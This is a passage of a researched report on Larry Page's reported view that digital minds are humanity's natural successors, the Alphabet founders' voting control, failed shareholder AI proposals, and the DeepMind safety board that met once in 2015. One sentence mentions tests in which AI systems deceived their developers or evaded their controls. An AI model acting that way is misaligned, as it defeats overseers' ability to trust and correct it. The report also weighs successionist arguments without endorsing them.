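# Larry Page's views on digital successors and Google's conduct on AI safety

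## Who controls Google, and how could a founder's belief affect its AI work?

Larry Page is an American computer scientist who founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998. He ran Google, and after 2015 its new parent company Alphabet, for more than eleven of the next twenty-one years. Acquaintances report that Page regards digital minds as the natural next step in evolution and has called it "speciesist" to favour humans over them. Page and Brin still hold a majority of the votes in Alphabet, and Google is one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, so it is worth asking whether Page's reported view has affected what Google does.

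Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Digital successors are AI systems that would replace humans as the leading form of intelligent life, and successionism is the view that this replacement would be acceptable or good. Someone can think that a digital mind's interests count as much as a person's without wanting it to replace people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and it is usually treated as a milestone toward digital successors. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, which includes keeping them under human control.

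Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google and Alphabet. He joined Google in 2004 and rose through its Chrome and Android businesses. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google bought in 2014. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its in-house AI research team, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the company's Gemini models. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took charge.

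### Who held which post

The dates for Page, Brin and Pichai come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a US company sends its shareholders before their yearly vote.

| Period | Chief executive of Google | Chief executive of Alphabet | Founders' other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1998 – July 2001 | Page | – | Brin: president and chairman |
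| July 2001 – April 2011 | Eric Schmidt | – | Page: president, products; Brin: president, technology |
| April 2011 – Oct 2015 | Page | – | Brin: president of Google (from May 2011) |
| Oct 2015 – Dec 2019 | Pichai | Page | Brin: president of Alphabet |
| Since Dec 2019 | Pichai | Pichai | Both: directors only |

Page was in charge when Google bought DeepMind. From October 2015 to December 2019, he headed Google's parent company and was Pichai's superior. Pichai and the board are formally responsible for anything after that.

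The founders gave up daily management in 2019 but kept their seats on Alphabet's board. Seven of the ten directors are independent, and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, has chaired the board since January 2018. Both founders are still technically employees, on a salary of $1 a year. Page also chairs the board's Executive Committee, whose only other members are Brin and Pichai. Alphabet describes it as an administrative committee, and it held no meetings in 2025, so it is probably not where the three men settle Google's AI strategy.

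By 2023 Brin had come out of retirement and was in the office three or four days a week, discussing new AI research with staff and helping with some hiring, according to press reports summarised in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This complicates any simple account of a founder's influence, because it was Page who made the remark about speciesism, but Brin who went back to work on Gemini.

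### How the founders keep control

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class C shares carry none. Class B shares, the super-voting shares, carry ten votes each and do not trade on any exchange. Insiders own nearly all of the Class B shares.

On 6 April 2026, Alphabet had 5.82 billion Class A shares, with one vote each, and 836 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, for a total of 14.18 billion votes. Page's 389 million Class B shares gave him 3.89 billion votes, or 27.4% of the total. Brin's 359 million gave him 25.3%, so together they had 52.7%. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet lists, had 2.5%. If each Class A and Class B share had carried one vote, Page would have had 5.8% and Brin 5.4%.

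Neither founder alone has a majority of the votes. Page would need nearly half of the remaining votes if Brin opposed him, so he could not outvote the other shareholders to act on a belief that only he held.

Their joint position is also slowly getting stronger. Page held the same number of Class B shares two years earlier, when they carried 26.7% of the votes (Alphabet, 2024). His percentage rose because the total number of votes shrank. Alphabet gives its staff stock awards in Class C shares, so even very large awards don't reduce the founders' voting power.

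Alphabet's shareholders elect its directors but do not vote on which model to train or which contract to sign. Under the company's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, directors need a majority of the voting power present at the meeting to be elected. The directors appoint the executive officers, who serve at the board's discretion, according to Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement. Acting together, Page and Brin could replace the board and, through a new board, Pichai.

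### What shareholders have asked for on AI

Investors can also put their own proposals on the ballot. These are usually requests, which a board may decline even if they pass. Since 2024, a growing number of investor proposals at Alphabet have concerned AI.

In 2024 one group wanted the charter of the board's audit committee to make it responsible for overseeing the company's AI activities and ensuring that managers fully carried out the AI Principles, Google's published rules for its AI work. SHARE (2026), a Canadian organisation that represents institutional investors, made a similar request two years later, arguing that the board had "eliminated clear accountability" for AI risks. The board replied that all its directors share responsibility for AI and that it had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once in 2025, and Alphabet does not list AI among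 its duties.

Other filers wanted a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, a human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising, or an account of "unethical or improper usage of external data" in building AI (PRI, *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*).

The proposal closest to military AI was Proposal 11 in 2026. Its backers wanted a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's oversight could let governments use its cloud and AI products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that the coalition behind the proposal managed $1.15 trillion, though its $2.2 billion of Alphabet stock was only about 0.05% of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also backed the proposal.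 Alphabet's board answered that its privacy framework and existing disclosures were enough. Two Jewish organisations, the Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens, objected that the proposal singled out Israel.

All of these proposals failed. The 2024 counts below come from Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024) and the 2026 counts from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a provider of company-filing data. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so the last column is an estimate that assumes Page and Brin cast all their votes against.

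| Year | Subject | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Support | Support without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Principles and board oversight | 935 | 11,693 | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| 2024 | AI misinformation | 2,223 | 10,396 | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| 2024 | Human rights and AI-driven ads | 2,342 | 10,276 | 18.5% | 45.7% |
| 2026 | Board oversight of AI | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| 2026 | Data privacy and government use (Proposal 11) | 744 | 11,588 | 6.0% | 15.2% |
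| 2026 | AI misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 23.4% |
| 2026 | Data used to build AI | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.2% | 30.9% |
| 2024 | One vote per share | 3,958 | 8,676 | 31.3% | 77.2% |
| 2026 | One vote per share | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31.1% | 78.7% |

Shareholders cast 12.65 billion votes on the 2024 misinformation proposal, counting abstentions. Subtracting the 7.53 billion votes the founders then had leaves 5.13 billion, of which the 2.22 billion in favour are 43.3%. The assumption that the founders voted against is safe enough, because no AI proposal in the table drew more than 2.35 billion votes in favour, Brin alone had about 3.6 billion, and abstentions ran only to tens of millions.

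Other ways of counting give higher figures. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024), a release from a group that campaigned for the misinformation proposal, put independent support at 45.7%, after also removing a small group of other insiders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excluded every Class B share, whoever owned it, and put support for the 2026 proposal on data used to build AI at 37.6%. As a share of all votes, support for that proposal was almost the same in 2026 as in 2025, when it was 12.3%.

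No AI proposal reached half the vote on any of these counts. Outside shareholders as a group also rejected them, and their support for the proposals on board oversight and misinformation fell by nearly half between 2024 and 2026. The founders' votes changed the result only on the proposal for one vote per share, which was about whether the founders should keep their control.

### From a belief to a company's conduct

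So if Page's reported view has affected Google's AI work since 2024, it has not been through votes that defeated AI proposals other shareholders wanted. It could have affected that work in several other ways.

The plainest way a founder's belief could affect Google's AI work is through a direct order. Page could give one as chief executive until December 2019, and any orders he gave may have left witnesses or emails. Neither founder has had that formal authority since, although a suggestion from someone who can help remove the board carries unusual weight. In *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters report of August 2026, Cai cites a source who describes Brin using "the implicit power he holds as Google's co-founder" to steer resources.

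The choice of executives could matter more and be harder to detect, because a founder has no need to give orders if the person in charge already shares his priorities or guesses at them. Pichai got both of his promotions by taking over jobs that Page was leaving. But a founder could have picked Pichai for his record with Chrome and Android, or because he wanted a chief executive unlikely to slow AI down, and an outsider cannot tell which from the appointment alone.

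A founder could also affect safety work by influencing how Alphabet divides money and computing power. Alphabet's capital spending reached $91.4 billion in 2025, up 74% from the year before, and its own AI chips are still in short supply. Safety researchers need some of the same chips as the teams that train Gemini. If a founder presses for more computing power for one project, less may be left for safety work, even if the founder never mentions safety.

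A founder's failure to ask whether a safeguard is in place is hardly evidence that he thinks it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. That belief could explain why he didn't ask, but so could trust in Pichai or a loss of interest in running a company.

Each case in Google's record therefore needs the same four questions:

1. Did a founder act, by an order, a vote, an appointment or a decision about resources?
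2. Did the act point the way the belief predicts?
3. Would profit or competition predict the same act?
4. Did companies whose leaders do not hold the belief do the same?

If a founder's successionism influenced Google's AI work, the company would probably put less effort into keeping AI under human control, build it more hastily, and resist outsiders with the power to stop it. Successionism gives no particular reason to sell software to an army. A successionist might even favour careful safety work, so that the successors turn out well.

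The third and fourth questions matter most, because an act is evidence of the belief's influence only to the extent that the act would have been less likely without the belief. To use invented numbers, if a company under a successionist founder would drop a certain safeguard nine times in ten, and an ordinary company in the same market would drop it eight times in ten, then seeing it dropped should raise the odds that successionism played a part by a factor of only 9/8. If the ordinary company would have dropped it one time in ten, the factor is nine. The comparison with other companies gives a rough estimate of how often an ordinary company would drop the safeguard. It is rough partly because other executives may hold similar views and keep quiet about them.

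By this test, the founders' votes against AI oversight are weak evidence of a successionist motive. A successionist might well oppose tighter oversight of AI, but so would owners who merely wanted to run the company without interference. The board had recommended rejecting all ten shareholder proposals in 2026, on subjects from climate goals to immigration policy, and none won as many votes as Page alone holds. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a close comparison. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also holds super-voting shares but is not known for views like Page's. A similar proposal on AI misinformation failed there in 2024, even though it won 56.3% of the independent vote by Open MIC's count.

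## What have Page and Brin said about digital minds replacing people?

Larry Page has left almost no first-hand record of his views on digital successors. Public accounts of them come from people who heard him talk, or from writers who interviewed those people. Most concern one argument with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, at a party in California's Napa Valley. Page is not known to have publicly confirmed or denied the remarks attributed to him, and he did not respond when the Wall Street Journal asked him for comment in 2025.

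### The argument at Musk's party

The fullest account from a named eyewitness is by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) dates the party to 18 July 2015. Tegmark and Page had dinner with their wives and discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page thought was a red herring. Later, after cocktails, Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

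According to Tegmark, Page believed that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. Page also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. His main worries were that "AI paranoia" would delay this future or lead to a military takeover of AI. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "specieist" (the spelling varies between accounts) for treating some life forms as inferior merely because they were made of silicon.

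Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) described the same night in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article published six years after Tegmark's book. They drew on interviews with more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. In their account, Page, who has a vocal-cord condition, whispered his vision beside a fire pit. He said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. He later called the "specieist" insult "the last straw".

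Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, did not witness the exchange, and Musk was one of his sources. In an extract from the biography, carried by the magazine service Readly as *The control key* (2023), Musk warns that AI might make humans irrelevant or even extinct. Page asks why it would matter if machines someday surpassed humans in intelligence, even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk replies that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light in the universe. Isaacson writes that Page considered this "sentimental nonsense", which is Isaacson's summary of Page's reaction, not a quotation. Others, including Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), have since repeated the phrase as if it were Page's own.

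Musk has told the story many times. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that Page wanted "basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible". He said that when he asked Page how they would make sure humanity was okay, Page called him a speciesist. Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist* reports that Musk said there had been witnesses but did not name them.

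Musk went further in April 2026, when he testified under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he co-founded in 2015. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Musk said he called that insane, and Page then called him a speciesist.

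### 2013 or 2015?

Business Insider pointed out that Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while the Times places it in 2015. The evidence for 2015 is much stronger. Tegmark was there, wrote about it within two years and gives the exact day. Metz and colleagues describe the party as Musk's 44th birthday celebration, and Musk turned 44 in 2015. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the court the conversation took place in 2015. The 2017 publication of Tegmark's book sometimes causes confusion, but nobody who was present dates the quarrel to that year.

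Isaacson uses the quarrel to explain why Musk was dismayed to hear, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy DeepMind. If the quarrel happened in July 2015, more than a year after the sale, it can't explain his dismay.

The disagreement predated the party, though. In Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published two months earlier, Musk confides his fear that Page might be building AI-enhanced robots "capable of destroying mankind". Science Friday reprinted the passage as *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*. Isaacson also describes late-night talks about AI at Page's house from about 2012. The two men may well have had a similar argument in 2013, and Isaacson may have combined the two arguments.

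### Which witnesses to believe

Page almost certainly called Musk a speciesist. Tegmark heard it, Musk has said so repeatedly, and the Times cited two guests. Those guests are anonymous and one of them could be Tegmark or Musk, so the three accounts may not be fully independent. Still, the Times report contains details missing from Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, such as the prediction that humans and machines would merge.

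Portraying Page as reckless would help the cause Tegmark promotes, but Tegmark describes him fondly. He calls Page thoughtful and soft-spoken, says he defended his position eloquently, and records Page's worry about a military takeover of AI, which a hostile witness might have left out. He also wrote nine years before the trial. The main weakness of his account is that it summarises, in his own words, a long argument held late at night after drinks. "Digital utopianism", for example, is Tegmark's name for Page's position.

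Musk is a less reliable witness on this subject. When he testified, he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and his own AI company, xAI, competes with Google. In the story, he is also the man who founded OpenAI to protect humanity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle there and had "sour grapes". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) described the speciesist story as already "oft-told" by the time of the trial.

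Testifying under oath does make lying riskier, but the jury did not have to decide what Page had said in 2015. The judge had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", SecurityWeek reported.

The remark about extinction is the most damaging thing anyone has attributed to Page, and Musk is the only source for it. It does not appear in Tegmark's account, in the Times report or in Musk's 2023 interview with Carlson, even though Musk was describing the same exchange in that interview. It also fits poorly with *Life 3.0*, where Musk presses Page on why he is so sure that digital life won't destroy everything people care about. Someone who thought human extinction was fine would have had less need to be sure. Over eleven years of retelling, "why would it matter if machines surpassed us?" could easily have become "it would be fine if they wiped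 us out." Page may have said exactly what Musk swore he said, but until someone else who was there confirms it, the remark should count as one interested person's recollection.

The end of Page's friendship with Musk is also weak evidence of Page's philosophy. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, to OpenAI. That dispute over staff could have ended the friendship even if the two had agreed about AI.

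### What Page has said in public

Page has said little in public about human survival, but his clearest remarks suggest that he cares about it. In an interview with Charlie Rose at a TED event in 2014, he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity because Musk "wants to go to Mars, to back up humanity", which he called "a worthy goal" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). It would be odd to praise that plan while thinking it didn't matter whether humanity survived. However, Page was complimenting a friend, and he spoke a year before the argument in Napa.

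Musk told Carlson that Page had also said publicly that Google's whole goal was to build AGI, and Futurism thought that was true. That goal is weak evidence of whether Page wants people replaced, because Hassabis has also spent his career trying to build AGI, and he and his co-founders made safety conditions part of DeepMind's sale.

More recent reports of Page's opinions are still second-hand. *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (Fraga, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk said Page might be right about exploring the galaxy with self-replicating probes. A few days later, a podcast host repeated a story that Page had answered "five nines", or 99.999%, to a question about computing in orbit, and Musk endorsed it. *Musk Backs Secondhand Page Claim as Google Tests Orbital AI* (EconoTimes, 2026) traced the figure to the podcast. Both stories are consistent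 with Tegmark's description of Page as wanting life to spread through space in digital form, but neither addresses what should happen to people.

Nobody has produced a statement in Page's own words like those of Richard Sutton, a declared successionist who helped pioneer reinforcement learning and was a senior scientist at DeepMind. Jacobin reported that Sutton has said publicly that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

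### Three claims and what each predicts

The accounts of Page's view run together three claims:

- **Replacement would be acceptable.** This is successionism, a judgement about what is valuable.
- **Free digital minds would almost certainly turn out well.** This is a forecast. Someone who cares deeply about humanity could believe it, and would be horrified to find it was wrong.
- **Humans will merge with machines.** This is also a forecast, in which people survive in a changed form.

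Only the claim that replacement would be acceptable implies indifference to human survival. Musk himself holds a version of the claim about merging. According to Roytburg, he told the court that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, aims to achieve AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis".

| Account | Replacement acceptable? | Digital minds turn out well? | Humans merge with machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
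| Tegmark, 2017 | Unclear: digital life is the "desirable" next step | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Musk to Carlson, 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Isaacson, 2023 | Unclear: why would it matter if machines surpassed humans? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | Unclear: the best intelligence would win | Suggested: a "digital utopia" | Yes |
| Musk in court, 2026 | Yes: human extinction would be fine if AI survived | Suggested: AI would bring utopia | Not mentioned |

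The entries marked "unclear" leave open whether the speaker expected or wanted digital minds to replace people. Someone can welcome digital life as the next step in evolution and still expect humans to live alongside it, just as reptiles survived the arrival of mammals. "The best would win" sounds harsher, but Page may have been predicting a contest without hoping that humans would lose.

The three claims also have different implications for safety spending. If Page thought replacement acceptable, he would see little reason to fund research meant to keep people in control, beyond what customers, courts and regulators demanded.

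If Page merely expected free digital minds to turn out well, he would also spend little on safety research, because it would look unnecessary. He might even think it harmful, since restrictions on digital minds could look to him like the enslavement he warned against. But people should revise their forecasts in light of evidence, and when tests showed AI systems deceiving their developers or evading their controls, someone who held this view and cared about people would have a reason to start spending.

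We can predict little about total spending from a belief in merging with AI. The belief might shift some money towards brain implants, and it gives some reason to keep AI under control until people can merge with it.

A small safety budget at Google would not show that Page is indifferent to human survival, because misplaced optimism would lead to the same budget. Google's response after finding a serious danger is more revealing. Page also reportedly fears a military takeover, which suggests he would want to keep Google's AI away from armies.

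### Is it wrong to favour humans?

Page's insult rests on a serious argument. The word "speciesism" comes from the debate about animals, but its reasoning can also apply to machines. It is wrong to torture people because they feel pain, have plans and care how their lives go, and none of that seems to depend on being built from cells. If a machine had the same feelings and plans, ignoring them because it ran on silicon would be a prejudice, like ignoring someone's suffering because of their race. According to Isaacson, Page made this argument by asking why consciousness in a machine, if it were possible, would not be just as valuable as human consciousness.

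A successionist can go further and argue that digital successors could be our descendants in the same sense as future generations of people. Every generation dies and leaves the world to another, whose values it would not entirely share. Most people don't regard this as a catastrophe, because they see their descendants as carrying on something they care about. Tegmark traces this tradition to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote the 1988 book *Mind Children*.

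But equal worth does not make extinction acceptable. If a person and a digital mind count equally, then killing the person to make room for the digital mind is as wrong as the reverse. Someone who thinks human extinction would be fine must also assume that it doesn't matter who has good lives, as long as someone does. Many people who reject speciesism would also reject that assumption.

The argument also depends on the machines being conscious, or at least having something that matters morally. If Page, in his dinner conversation with Tegmark, called machine consciousness a red herring because an AI could be powerful without it, he had a point. But if he meant that consciousness makes no difference to whether a digital future is worth having, he was giving up the best reason for thinking that silicon minds deserve equal treatment.

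In Isaacson's account, Musk accepted the charge with his best-known answer, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." He was declaring a loyalty more than making an argument, though loyalty can be defensible. Most people think parents may put their own children first but may not harm other people's children to do it. By analogy, people could be entitled to resist being replaced but not to mistreat digital minds.

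In Tegmark's account, Musk asked the stronger question of how Page could be so confident that things would go well. Even someone with no preference for humans could ask this, because an AI that destroyed humanity might also fail to create anything worth having.

Musk's forecast has since come to resemble Page's. In a December 2026 interview for Tablet magazine, he said humans might be only the "bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. He added that he was still on humanity's side and hoped superintelligent AI would protect people, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026).

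In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that he could accept some successors but not others, and he listed what he hoped Page was thinking about. He wanted the successors to be conscious, because a universe without consciousness might be a total loss. He would be more willing to accept them if they were distinct individuals rather than one hive mind. He also hoped they would have art, philosophy and curiosity, which might not survive in an AI ruthlessly optimised for a single goal.

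Alexander doubted that merging would save humanity. He pointed out that people have never merged with their cars or laptops, and that a human brain might soon be a burden to the AI attached to it. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

Alexander then imagined a fleet of advanced, conscious aliens on its way to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He bet that even Page would want humanity to defend itself. Wanting that doesn't seem like a prejudice, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to want to survive English colonisation. His reason is that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not use force. The example counts against replacement by conquest,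 but a successionist could agree with all of this and still welcome a future in which people gradually and willingly died out.

Alexander also argued that acceptable successors will not appear by default, and that creating them takes much the same work as making AI trustworthy. If he is right, a careful successionist would fund substantial safety research. Successionists would then neglect safety mainly if they also expected digital minds to turn out well by themselves. Tegmark attributes that expectation to Page, and it could explain any neglect of safety at Google better than whether Page cares if people survive.

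### What Brin has said

Sergey Brin has made no known first-hand statement welcoming the replacement of people by AI. Claims that "Google's founders" want this rest, in Brin's case, on his long association with Page.

The nearest thing to a comment came from Brin, in an interview with the hosts of the All-In podcast in Miami on 20 May 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). An interviewer asked whether he agreed with Page's reported remark that humans were a stepping stone in evolution. "Sometimes us nerdy guys go and have a little too much wine," Brin replied, and joked that he had already had two glasses. He then said that AI was better than he was at some maths and coding, but that this "doesn't really bother me" because he used it as a tool. He said he might look at it differently if AI became more capable.

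Brin did not deny that Page had made the remark, and he treated it as the kind of thing people say at parties. He also did not say that humans should stay in charge, though he had an easy chance to. This is only weak evidence that he agreed with Page, since he was bantering on stage and went on to talk about AI as something people use.

Another joke from the same interview suggests that Brin doesn't share Page's view. Brin said that AI models tend to do better if you threaten them, even with physical violence, but that people "feel weird about that". Someone who believed digital minds deserve the same consideration as people would probably feel weird about it too, at least if he thought today's models were anything like such minds.

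Brin sounded uncertain about where AI is heading, but not especially worried. He told the All-In hosts that he didn't really know how to think about his children's future, because AI was already ahead of them in some subjects. At Google's I/O conference the same month, he doubted that anyone could predict what the world would be like in a decade, because AI was moving so fast, according to a profile that accompanies *Short Preview of Sabrina debating AGI with Google founder Sergey Brin* (2026). His memo to Gemini staff earlier that year urged them to work harder to reach AGI first, but rivals who haven't accused anyone of speciesism share that ambition, so the memo is little evidence that he wants digital minds to replace people.

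## What happened to the safety board DeepMind's founders asked for?

Larry Page was running Google when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. The lab's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold on condition that a safety board would oversee their most powerful technology. Page attended the board's only publicly known meeting.

### What DeepMind asked for

Hodson put the price Google paid for DeepMind at $600 million in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 report for The Economist's 1843 magazine. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine* (2026), put it at £400 million, or $658 million, in a talk for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*.

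Accounts differ on how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. According to Hodson, it had plenty of cash and a plan to fund research by designing games. *Book review*, a post on the website LessWrong about Mallaby's book, describes growing financial trouble after the investor Peter Thiel declined to invest more in late 2012. Either way, Hassabis disliked raising money, and he wanted more computing power than a start-up could easily buy.

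Google had two rivals. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered more money, and Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis went to dinner at Zuckerberg's house partly to hurry Google along. Zuckerberg turned out to be as thrilled by augmented reality and 3D printing as he was by AI, and Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much more AI mattered. Metz and colleagues report in the New York Times that Zuckerberg also would not accept DeepMind's safety conditions.

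The other rival was Elon Musk, who had put $5 million into DeepMind to keep an eye on it. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes Musk and his friend Luke Nosek shutting themselves in a closet during a Los Angeles party to talk to Hassabis over Skype for an hour. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis turned him down because, in Mallaby's account, Musk had no serious computing power.

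The founders had worried about AI before Google made an offer. In 2012 Hassabis warned Musk that machines might surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Suleyman pushed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*. Hassabis hoped the best AI developers would work as a single team, like the Manhattan Project, instead of racing each other. A board that included influential outsiders might have helped keep them working together. The founders also had their own position to protect, since Hassabis wanted Google's money and computers without giving up control of the lab.

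DeepMind's founders reportedly set two conditions: an independent board would oversee any AGI that DeepMind built, and nobody would use the lab's technology for military purposes or surveillance. Google's later military contracts tested that ban. Neither company has published the contract containing these conditions, so outsiders know its terms only from what people have told reporters.

The board became public knowledge almost at once. Within weeks of the sale, the ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. They found so little information that they could only weigh rumours about robot armies, which had spread because Google had bought seven robotics companies the month before the sale.

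9to5Google later quoted an interview that described Hassabis as "setting up an ethics board inside Google". Hassabis said people at Google needed to be aware of AI's possible downsides, but laughed that his programs were "still playing Atari games". A board inside Google would have been a weaker check than the independent one Metz and colleagues describe, and without the contract there is no way to tell which one Google had promised.

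### One meeting at SpaceX

Metz and colleagues date the board's first meeting to 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale. Musk, who had taken a seat on the board despite failing to stop the deal, hosted it at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis and Suleyman came, as did Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Metz and colleagues also list Sergey Brin and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival.

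DeepMind's founders described their plans and acknowledged the risks. In a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", Suleyman warned that AI would spread disinformation and take so many jobs that the public would turn on Google. He wanted Google to share its wealth with people who lost their jobs, through a universal basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the fears were overblown, and Page sided with Schmidt, saying that AI would create more jobs than it took away.

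The disagreement on record was therefore about jobs and money. Only four weeks earlier, at Musk's party in Napa, Page and Musk had argued about whether digital minds should replace people, but neither Isaacson nor Metz and colleagues describe the board discussing that question. They also don't mention the meeting producing any rules for DeepMind or any power to stop a project. Musk concluded that the board was, as Isaacson puts it, "basically bullsh-t".

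Isaacson writes that Musk responded to the meeting by hosting dinners about how to counter Google, and then by taking his fears about AI to President Obama in May 2015. That order is wrong if the meeting took place in August 2015, which is probably the better date, since Isaacson also seems to have dated the Napa quarrel two years too early. In that case Musk was lobbying the president three months before he met Google's leaders, so disappointment with the meeting can't have started his campaign.

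By December 2015 Musk was helping to launch OpenAI as a rival to Google. In messages published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he urged his partners to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook was spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He wrote that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". That talent included Ilya Sutskever, whom Page and Brin repeatedly tried to keep at Google, according to Musk's testimony as reported in Dawn.

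Hoffman also supported OpenAI, so two people who had heard DeepMind's plans as its overseers were now backing a competitor. Hardly any company would have kept briefing them, whatever it thought about safety. In a passage quoted by *Book review*, Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited both men in good faith and that they used what they heard "to double-cross" Hassabis.

That is mostly DeepMind's side of the story. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, while Hassabis was still running the lab for Google and could blame Musk more easily than Page.

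Mallaby also talked to critics and rivals, and the LessWrong reviewer found most of the book carefully researched, apart from slips such as confusing the Future of Life Institute with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The book is good evidence that Hassabis felt betrayed, but weaker evidence that Musk learned anything at SpaceX that he needed for OpenAI, because Musk had invested in DeepMind and had known its aims since 2012.

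### The years of silence

Google could have kept the board after OpenAI's launch by replacing Musk and Hoffman with people who had no stake in a competitor, such as academics or retired judges. If it did, it never told the public.

Reporters kept asking about the board, and in December 2016 Nature World News (2016) wrote that its members' names were still secret. Suleyman had said that year that the board would concentrate on fully general learning systems, and that the risks it was meant for were decades away. Google was also assembling a team of academics, economists, lawyers and policy researchers to work on the problem, but it had only three or four members. When someone asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to choose the board without any oversight, he replied that he had said exactly the same thing to Larry Page, whose answer is unknown.

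In October 2017 DeepMind opened a unit to study the ethics of AI and its effects on society. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) cited a Guardian report that this unit was not the promised board. The article said the board had "convened in early 2016", but that its members and the subjects they discussed were unknown. Either the date is a mistake or a second group, without Musk, had started to meet. Nobody outside could check which explanation was right, because Google and DeepMind kept the membership secret.

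Such a board could reasonably be kept private, because its members would hear trade secrets and might speak more freely if nobody could lobby them. But DeepMind had shown that it could run more open oversight. In 2016 it set up a health division, which made an app to warn hospital doctors when patients were getting worse, and Suleyman appointed a panel of prominent outsiders to review the division's work. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, said members were free to speak publicly because they had no duty of confidentiality.

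Even that panel had little power. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought it was more for show than for oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. They said that when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. If the story is true, the DeepMind founder who was keenest on a safety board was unwilling to give outsiders real authority, and Page isn't solely to blame for the weak oversight.

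### A contract for AGI

Hodson's report also described a much stronger board than the one that met at SpaceX. A person familiar with the deal told him that in the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" drawn up by senior barristers in London. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab created it, so that Google could not simply take it. Another source said all three DeepMind founders sat on this board.

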